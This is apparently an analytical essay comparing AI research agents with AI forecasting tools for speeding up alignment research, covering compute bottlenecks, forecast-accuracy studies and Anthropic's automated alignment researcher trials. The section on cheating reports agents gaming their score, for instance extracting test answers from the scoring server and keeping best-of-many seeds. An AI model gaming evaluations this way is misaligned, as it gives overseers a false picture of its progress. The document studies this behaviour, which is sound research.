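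They got these results by making the simulations larger to suit the machine. This gave the processors much more work to share, while the sequential parts, such as loading the program, hardly grew. Gustafson argued that people with a faster computer usually decide how long they are willing to wait and solve as detailed a problem as that time allows, rather than solving the same problem in less time.

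Researchers with agents would probably do the same. In case E, a researcher might ask for four times as many experiments, since the agent does the coding. The larger project would have taken 230 hours by hand. If setting the problem and checking still took only five hours, the researcher could claim to be 46 times as productive, instead of 16.

But a researcher who would never have run those extra experiments by hand presumably didn't think them worth the effort. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes how much faster AI makes the tasks people did before, how much faster it makes the tasks they choose once they have it, and how much more value they produce. For example, a software engineer spends four hours a day writing documents, which take one hour each, and four hours on code changes, which take five hours each. If AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, the engineer can do the old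 day's work 1.7 times as fast. If they still split their time equally, the new day's work would have taken three times as long without AI. Under METR's assumption about how documents and code contribute to value, that new day's work is worth 2.2 times as much as the old day's.

METR shows that the gain in value lies between the other two figures under some simplifying assumptions, including that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. Under these assumptions, the gain in value in the invented project would be between 16 and 46 times. METR warns that the assumptions may fail in practice, for instance when people misjudge how much time AI saves them.

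For tasks that people hardly did before, the time saved can greatly overstate the value gained. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call these "Cadillac tasks". One of the two researchers began building personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app might have taken months by hand, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. An alignment team could likewise overstate its gains if it valued every extra experiment by the hours it would once have taken.

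The model also treats every finished project as equally valuable. A team that goes from 10 projects a month to 160 needs 150 more questions, and it has probably already picked its best ones. If the agents' average result were worth less than about a fifth as much as that of researchers with the predictor in case C, the agents would produce less value per human hour despite finishing over five times as many projects.

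The same omission may understate the predictor's value. If half of a researcher's questions weren't worth asking and the predictor in case A helped them avoid all of those questions, its gain in worthwhile projects per human hour would be 2.5 instead of 1.25, which is more than the predictor in case B achieves by writing code.

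## Computing power and waiting time as limits

In the invented example, a team with research agents could finish 160 projects a month only if it had enough chips. Otherwise, most of the experiments would have to wait.

A training run takes time because its steps have to happen in order. At each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the model and then adjust it. The next step starts from the adjusted model, so it can't begin early. Splitting each batch across more chips can shorten the run, up to a point. An agent that thinks 30 times faster than a person can write the code and read the results sooner, but the run itself takes just as long.

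Chips also limit how many experiments a team can run. Suppose that an alignment team has 100 chips, or 72,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. A small experiment that needs 8 chips for 20 hours uses 160 chip-hours, so the team can run 450 a month. A large one that needs all 100 chips for five days uses 12,000 chip-hours, so the team can run six, however many agents it has. The earlier formula for throughput therefore needs a third term:

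min(N / T, H / h, C / c),

where C is the number of chip-hours available each month and c the number each project uses. The first two terms are still the limits set by the projects' duration and the staff's hours.

If each of those six large experiments depends on the one before, they take 30 days even if agents lose no time between runs. To finish sooner, the team needs more chips, smaller experiments or good reasons to skip some of them.

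### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports how much five AI researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, expected this to matter. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour. It would also get free computing power to run the copies, while its supply of chips for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

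| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Overall progress in AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2, 10 years' in 4–5, 30 years' in 10 |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' progress in 1.5 |
| 3 | 8–11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' progress in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in 0.3, 10 years' in 3–4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1, 10 years' in 1–2 |

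Forethought summarises the overall speed-up as between 2 and 20 times, which is very little for 900 times the labour. Most of the researchers thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said their experiments were already waiting for computing power.

Researchers disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. Two thought better experimental design would speed up the experimental part of a project by only 10–15%, while two others expected that part to go at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. One argued that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the data limits how well anyone can choose them. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so better choices could help enormously. This disagreement matters a lot for the predictor because its main contribution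 would be better choices of experiments.

The interviews are inconclusive because they covered only five people, found through the interviewers' professional networks. Forethought considers these people most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews were also about research to make AI more capable, which may need more computing power than alignment research.

### How far labour can replace chips

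Economists would describe this as a question about the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If companies respond by using σ% more computing power per worker, the elasticity is σ. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps research output.

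The usual formula, if labour and computing power have equal weight, is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where R is research output, K computing power and L labour, all relative to today's level. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.) The table keeps K at 1 and adds labour.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 900 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
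|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 30 | No limit |
| 2.58 | About 300 | No limit |

The researchers' range of 2 to 20 times would fit elasticities from 0.5 to a little below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that with an elasticity of 0.83, even unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30 times.

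Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared research computing power per employee with the price of computing power relative to wages, across 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. One version of their model gave 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace computing power. Another gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace computing power at all.

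The first version counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if it can replace labour. The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't replace these experiments with labour.

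Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who don't do research.

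The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, takes a middle position. In the model, experiment throughput depends on coding labour and computing power, with a median elasticity of about 0.87, which the forecasters chose partly by judgement. As AI does more of the coding, further improvements in coding matter less because computing power becomes the bottleneck. "Research taste", or skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, multiplies the value of throughput. Doubling taste therefore doubles research effort, while doubling the number of coders raises it by less than half. This would favour a good predictor, but it follows from how the forecasters built the model and is not independent evidence.

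*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing an elasticity. Whitfill and Wu, whose earlier findings the paper calls inconclusive, are among its authors. The paper treats computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers as separate inputs, either of which could become a bottleneck. If a company spends its money efficiently, a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the research budget, so a company that spent 60% of its budget on experiments would gain 0.6% from 1% more computing power for them. This rule only works for small changes, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of 900 times the labour.

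Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by about 15%. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the recent gain at about 9% per point, based on Anthropic employees' estimate that Claude makes them four times as productive, but they think the employees' estimate is very likely too high. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of these researchers add that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming.

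Giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power would provide better evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, proposes randomising computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Alignment teams could answer the same question.

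### Scarce chips favour better choices

To see how this affects the comparison between predictors and agents, suppose that the five researchers on the team with 100 chips have 800 hours a month between them, and that each experiment takes 40 hours of their time, or 5 hours if agents do most of the work. Suppose also that one experiment in four teaches them something useful, and that a good predictor raises this to one in two. The table shows how many experiments the team runs each month and how many are useful.

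| | Small experiments (chips allow 450) | Large experiments (chips allow 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 run, 5 useful | 6 run, 1.5 useful |
| Predictor | 20 run, 10 useful | 6 run, 3 useful |
| Agents | 160 run, 40 useful | 6 run, 1.5 useful |
| Agents with a predictor | 160 run, 80 useful | 6 run, 3 useful |

With small experiments, agents produce four times as many useful results as the predictor. With large experiments, the predictor doubles the number of useful results, while agents don't increase it but do save the researchers 210 hours a month. The best experiment also depends on how scarce chips are. A team with plenty of chips should run the experiment that gives the most information, but when chips are scarce it should choose the one that gives the most information per chip-hour, which may be smaller and less conclusive.

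But agents may choose experiments better than people do, which the table does not account for. They have plenty of time to think during a five-day run. Forethought's interviewees also suggested that AI researchers could remove subtle mistakes before a run starts, watch every run constantly and stop the hopeless ones early. If agents did this well, they would get more useful results from the same six experiments. Good judgement is therefore more valuable when chips are scarce, but this gives the predictor an advantage only if its forecasts are better than the agents' own.

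Agents may make little progress even when experiments are cheap. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help pick apples, and notes that many observers think agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. Two of the contest's most active human contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A predictor that recognised those ideas in advance could save a lot of time, even though the experiments are cheap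 to run.

### Which alignment experiments need many chips

Nobody seems to have published figures on how much computing power alignment research needs, but the kind of experiment gives a rough idea. The study of disturbed activations used fairly small models that were already trained, so it needed few chips by the standards of AI companies. Many other interpretability studies also need few chips, as do tests of how a finished model answers prompts. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, usually takes more computing power than this but far less than training a model from scratch. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips does. Agents have a clear advantage in such work. Anthropic's trials of automated alignment researchers also used small models.

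Other questions require large training runs. To find out whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer, researchers may have to train one model with the material and one without it. To learn how a tendency to deceive develops during the training of a frontier model, they may need to repeat part of that training under different conditions. Each run could take weeks, and a team might get only a few attempts, so choosing better experiments would help most with these questions.

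Many questions could belong to either group, depending on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on the smallest models might have given it up. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson sees the same uncertainty as a crux in the debate about how quickly AI could improve itself. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in training efficiency might come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales.

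The two estimates by Whitfill and Wu also matter for alignment. Cheaper chips let researchers run more experiments every year if they can study a problem in a model of fixed size. But cheaper chips may not help at all if the problem appears only in the newest and largest models, because the experiments then grow along with the models. Neither computing power nor waiting time limits conceptual work, which needs no experiments.

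### The computing power that agents and predictors use

Agents and predictors also run on chips, and may draw on the same supply as experiments. The AI Futures Model assumes that future AI systems could replace all of a company's human coders using 5% of its computing power, and match its best researchers' taste using another 1%. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had already grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this statement, think running coding AI was probably still a small part of research spending.

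The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $600 would buy 240 chip-hours. Five researchers who each spent that much on 20 days a month would use 24,000 chip-hours, a third of the invented team's supply. The team could then run four large experiments a month instead of six. It could still run 300 small ones, more than its staff could check. The real cost may be lower, since OpenAI may have calculated the figure from the prices it charges customers.

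There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how much computing power a query to the Scientist AI would use. It could be a lot if the system has to generate and compare many explanations, and adding new results through another training run would use much more. Suppose a query takes one chip-hour and the team makes one query about each of 20 possible experiments before choosing one. The 20 chip-hours are negligible next to a large experiment that uses 12,000, but they add an eighth to the 160 used by a small one. If each experiment takes only one chip-hour, the team could run all 20 in the same number of chip-hours as the queries.

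## Tests of whether predictions can replace experiments

A predictor doesn't run experiments, so the most it can do to speed up research is make some of them unnecessary. It could identify the experiments that would teach researchers the most, or the ideas that will probably fail. The time saved depends on how well it forecasts results, which several groups have measured for today's language models.

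### Choosing experiments by what they would teach

Bengio and colleagues would estimate information gain from imagined results, as the label-swapping test illustrates. Suppose the predictor imagines an outcome under the theory that the model associates the word "dropout" with the effect of dropout. Lower accuracy has a probability of 0.9 under this theory and 0.5 overall, so if the imagined outcome is lower accuracy, the estimate is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. If the imagined outcome is good accuracy, which happens one time in ten, the estimate is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, which matches the full calculation.

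The experiment generator samples from the promising experiments instead of always proposing the one with the highest estimate, so a team gets a varied list to choose from, and a small error in one estimate doesn't rule out a good experiment.

However, all these probabilities come from the predictor. Suppose the true probability that swapped labels lower accuracy is 0.6 under one theory and 0.4 under the other. The test would then provide only 0.03 bits of information, but the predictor would estimate 0.53, and the team might spend days on the experiment and learn almost nothing.

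### A screening example

Researchers could also use a predictor as a simple filter. Suppose one idea in ten succeeds and testing an idea takes one experiment. Without a predictor, a success takes ten experiments on average. Now suppose a predictor passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, it passes 8 of the 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones, so the team runs 26 experiments and gets 8 successes, or one for every 3.25 experiments. But the predictor also rejects two good ideas, so the team needs 12.5 ideas per success instead of 10.

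In general, if a share b of ideas is good, and the predictor passes a share t of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones, then

experiments per success = 1 + (1 − b)f / (bt), and

ideas per success = 1 / (bt).

The gain shrinks quickly as the predictor passes more bad ideas as good (false alarms). The table keeps b at 10% and t at 80%.

| Bad ideas passed | Experiments per success |
|---|---|
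| 5% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 3.25 |
| 40% | 5.5 |
| 60% | 7.75 |
| 80% | 10 |

In the last row, the predictor passes good and bad ideas equally often, so it saves no experiments and still rejects a fifth of the good ideas. The invented project with a predictor's forecasts (case C) is based on the assumption that the forecasts halve the number of experiments. To do that here, the predictor would have to pass at most about 36% of the bad ideas.

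Screening also saves less when most ideas work. If half of them succeed, the same filter cuts the number of experiments per success from 2 to 1.25. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked language models for ideas to improve the score on small machine-learning tasks. The score improved with 88% of Claude Fable 5.1's ideas, 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. At an 88% success rate, the filter would save only about one experiment in eleven. The success rate is presumably much lower on harder problems, where people have already tried the obvious improvements.

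Losing the ideas a predictor rejects may not matter much if a model can easily propose new ones, unless one of the lost ideas was much better than the rest. The team wouldn't find out, because it doesn't run the rejected experiments. Running a few of them, chosen at random, would probably be a good way to check the predictor.

Screening can also conflict with choosing experiments by information gain. A filter would put an idea with a 95% chance of success at the top of the list, but a pass/fail test of that idea can provide at most 0.29 bits of information, compared with one bit for an idea with even odds.

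### Forecasting which of two ideas works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses already published results to test a predictor, because running thousands of experiments would be very expensive. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas from the same paper, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety rules). The task is to predict which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

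Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The fine-tuned model was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before fine-tuning. Other leading models of the time did little better than 52%, even with the same search tool.

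For comparison, the researchers recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics in language processing, one of which was alignment. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), while the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best expert on each topic, picked after the results were known, would have raised the human score to 60%. But the experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and worked from summaries of other people's ideas. They might well do better on their own projects, after thinking about them for weeks.

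Unpublished ideas provide a stricter test, because a model can't have seen the results. Wen and colleagues obtained 33 pairs of these ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%), which is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

A year later, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that a much smaller model can learn the task. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards in language processing and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on most of them. It got 77.1% of the test pairs right, while GPT-5, without this training, got 61.1%. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the same idea after they swapped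 the order of the two, so random guessing would score 25%. Wen and colleagues scored answers the same way, so they were a little harsh in describing scores near 50% as random guessing.

The small model lost its lead outside language processing, scoring 45.7% on pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, about the same as GPT-5. The best version of the model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs. So some of what it learned carries over to new data, but much of it seems specific to the field. This could be a problem for alignment research, which has fewer leaderboards to learn from and often needs new kinds of experiment.

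These accuracies can be converted roughly into the terms of the screening example by assuming that the predictor scores each idea and that the scores of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width. To pass 80% of the good ideas and only 20% of the bad ones, the predictor would need to pick the good idea from 88% of pairs containing one good and one bad. With 77% accuracy, a predictor that still passed 80% of the good ideas would also pass about 42% of the bad ones, and each success would take an average of 5.7 experiments. With 63.6% accuracy, each success would take 8.2. Forecasts this accurate would save between 18% and 43% of the experiments. The conversion is crude because the published pairs don't each consist of a success and a failure.

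### Forecasting how much an idea helps

Before a long training run, researchers want to know which idea is better and how much each is likely to help. Bansal and colleagues tested such predictions on 288 ideas for eight small machine-learning tasks. They asked three models to propose changes to a working solution, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it while still looking reasonable. The models implemented their ideas, and five models then predicted the scores.

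Claude Opus 5.5 made the best forecasts. It predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Under simple statistical assumptions, the idea it ranks highest would improve on the average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea would. That is useful to a team that can test only one idea. But all five models underestimated large changes, and their accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

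A filter based on forecasts would have missed one of the useful dog-breed ideas. GPT-6 Astra was asked for a change that would worsen the score, and it suggested making the initial classifier's regularisation (a penalty that keeps its weights small) ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop, but the score improved by almost as much. Bansal and colleagues conclude that forecasts can help researchers decide which ideas to try first but can't yet replace the experiments.

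Opus 5.5 also saw the code for each change, an advantage that a predictor might lack. An AI had already written that code, so the forecast could replace only the run. When Bansal and colleagues left out the code, the three strongest models forecast less accurately. A predictor whose users write their own code can save them most of that work only if it forecasts well from a description.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models forecast experiment scores from descriptions of the experiments, though the models could also see the scores of earlier experiments in the same project. They used 1,173 experiments and repeated 24 of them with new random seeds to estimate how much of the result is unpredictable noise. The best models closed about half the gap between this noise and the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last score. If the trend continues, models will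 close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

A team can also start an experiment and use a forecast to decide whether to finish it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with their settings and code, and had them predict the rest. The best models did about as well as the best curve-fitting method on smooth curves, and much better on the noisy curves of reinforcement learning. The paper then used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose one run to continue from each group of similar runs. The chosen runs' results were close to the best in their groups, and this method took 33–43% less training budget than the usual approach of continuing the runs currently ahead.

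Stopping a run early saves chip time and waiting but no coding, because the code has to be written before the run starts. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail, although those are the runs a team would most like to stop. With a predictor, somebody would also have to read the forecast and stop the run, while an agent could do both at any hour.

### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn's main test measured how much computing time good choices save. An AI or a human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, implemented and ran each experiment. The eight tasks included training language models and making them resist adversarial prompts, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jaffe and Sherburn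 compared the models with the best expert attempt at each task.

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final scores have improved much more slowly. The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything, which is an important part of the job. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

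This is the best evidence so far that an AI can choose experiments well enough to save a lot of time when chips are scarce. But Opus 5.5 worked as an agent, reading each result and deciding what to do next. People using a predictor would have to give it each result, which might take longer than running an experiment that lasts only a few minutes.

The tasks also had a clear score, which many alignment problems don't have. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of the tasks without telling the models how their work would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had known how theirs would be scored. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, but it is large enough to be worrying.

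Anthropic compared Claude's suggestions with the decisions of its own researchers. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed Claude models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's decision was better. It preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, its best model in April 2026, in 64%.

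The 64% doesn't show that Claude makes better decisions than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Even a mediocre alternative would often look better at these detours. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview's win rates were 64% at detours and 20% at strong moves, detours would have to make up more than two thirds of all decisions for it to win half overall.

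Using Claude as the judge may also have biased the result towards suggestions like those it would make itself. Anthropic used the 127 strong moves to check for this. They show that the judge doesn't favour Claude every time, but it could still have a smaller bias. The judge also knew that the researcher's decision had led to a detour, while nobody had tried Claude's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

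### From better choices to faster projects

None of these tests measured how long a whole research project takes. Jaffe and Sherburn came closest, but they gave the models the research question and counted only the time on the chip. Mule and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how much their model would help researchers who are looking for ideas.

The invented project gives a rough estimate of how much time forecasts might save. Coding, debugging and waiting take up 70 of its 100 hours. If all 70 hours went into trying out ideas, and forecasts removed 18% to 43% of the experiments, the project would take 70 to 87 hours, or be 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. This leaves out the time people would spend describing experiments to the predictor and thinking of ideas to replace the good ones it rejects. It also assumes that the predictor is as accurate on alignment questions as on benchmark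 scores, but many alignment experiments test something quite different, such as whether a model can detect that someone has disturbed its activations.

These tests also didn't use the Scientist AI, and there seems to be no published test of how well any version of it forecasts experimental results. If its probabilities are as reliable as Bengio hopes, it would be better suited to estimating information gain than models that consistently underestimate large effects. But today's language models were already trained on a huge amount of published research, and it isn't clear whether a Scientist AI would be better at predicting which experiments will work.

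Research agents can also use forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop. It was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no improvement.

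## Controlled trials of autonomous alignment researchers

Anthropic has published two trials in which research agents carried out the whole research cycle on an alignment problem, with human researchers' results for comparison. In April 2026, it reported that its automated alignment researchers had tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. In August, it reported that newer agents had tried to correct ten known faults, such as deception, in small models. Both problems are outcome-gradable, meaning that an automatic score measures how well each attempt worked. In both trials, the human researchers had a different task from the agents, so comparing their results requires some care.

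### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

To study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, researchers can use a weak model in place of the people and a stronger model in place of the advanced AI.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters to label training examples for a student model with 4 billion. (Jiaxin Wen also led the 2025 study on forecasting which of two research ideas works better.) The task was to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer, and the teacher's labels were often wrong. A student that copies the teacher's mistakes does no better than the teacher, but a student may have learned enough from earlier training to avoid some of them.

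The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the teacher's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the student trained on the teacher's labels, and C is the accuracy the same student reaches with correct labels. For example, if the teacher gets 60% right and a student with correct labels gets 80%, a student that gets 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that gets 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

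Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each agent had an isolated workspace and the code for the earlier methods. It could share findings on a forum, share code through a common store, and submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR. The researchers gave each agent a vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight, and left the rest to the agents. Within five days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model access, or about $22 per agent-hour.

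For example, one of the agents' methods achieved a PGR of 0.78. Before any training, it puts each question to the student in several wordings, with the two responses in both orders, and records how strongly and consistently the student prefers one of them. It uses this to estimate how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong, and corrects the labels with Bayes' rule. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and uses the trained student to correct them again. A human researcher could have thought of this, but making it succeed takes a lot of fiddly work.

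### Where the agents' speed came from

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the trial, reports that the agents worked for "five further days" after the human baseline and raised the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. Neither publication gives the researchers' working hours, so the table is based on an assumed eight hours a day for both researchers over the seven days. A point is 0.01 of PGR.

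| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 7 | 5 |
| Hours worked, all together | 112 (assumed) | 800 |
| Points gained | 23 | 74 |
| Points per day | 3.3 | 14.8 |
| Points per day for each worker | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Points per hour worked | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Together, the agents progressed 4.5 times as fast per day as the researchers, but there were also 4.5 times as many of them, so on average an agent gained as many points a day as a researcher. This comparison doesn't depend on the assumption about working hours. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, each agent worked 2.2 times as long per day as a researcher and made a bit less than half as much progress per hour. The researchers would have had to work almost 18 hours a day for their hourly progress to be as slow as the agents'.

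One could also credit the agents with the whole 0.97, since they developed their own methods. By that count, each agent gained 2.2 points a day, about 1.3 times as many as a researcher, but still fewer per hour worked.

The comparison may be unfair to the agents, because the later gains were probably much harder to get. The researchers had been tuning known methods and may already have got most of the improvement those methods allowed. At their average pace, they would have needed another 22 days to reach 0.97, but they might never have got there without a new idea. On the other hand, they weren't trying to invent new methods, so the trial doesn't show how far two people would get in a week if they tried. The trial shows that nine agents can make progress in five days that might take a small team weeks, but the evidence that a single agent works faster than a person is weak.

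The trial of nine agents doesn't establish Wen and colleagues' claim that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. A single training run in this trial could take nearly two hours, and a thousand agents would use up 800 agent-hours in 48 minutes, before most of them had any results to learn from.

The agents cost much less per hour of work than human researchers would have, but about the same in total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in the August trial, 112 hours of human work would cost $16,800, almost as much as the agents. The agents gained about three times as many points for the money. Neither figure includes setting up the problem. Wen and colleagues say they put substantial effort into making the tests hard to cheat, and that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than proposing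 such methods would have. They give no hours for either task, so we can't work out the human hours per project from the trial.

### Cheating and transfer

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a set of maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, or worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. Some extracted the test answers from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. Others trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the best result.

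None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated this way. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even the methods in the remaining entries were tuned on the test questions, and the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated anyway.

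A fairer test is to apply the methods to data the agents didn't work on. The researchers could adjust the methods' settings for the new data but couldn't change the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline on code. Another leading method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

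When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* said the results "vanished in production", which slightly overstates the finding. Anthropic's summary says it tested the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it tested the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. Nobody has reported a production test of the method with a PGR of 0.97.

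Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the production model's preferences between two responses, which were too weak to correct the labels. They measured these preferences in only one simple way, and a better measurement might have made the method work. But someone would have to develop it, and that time would count toward the project's total. After the five days, a developer that wanted a better production model had one candidate method, which didn't work yet.

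### Correcting ten known faults

The August trial covers more problems and has a larger human comparison group. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one fault to correct in a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each of the five then repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. They could read each other's results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each team worked until its score stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

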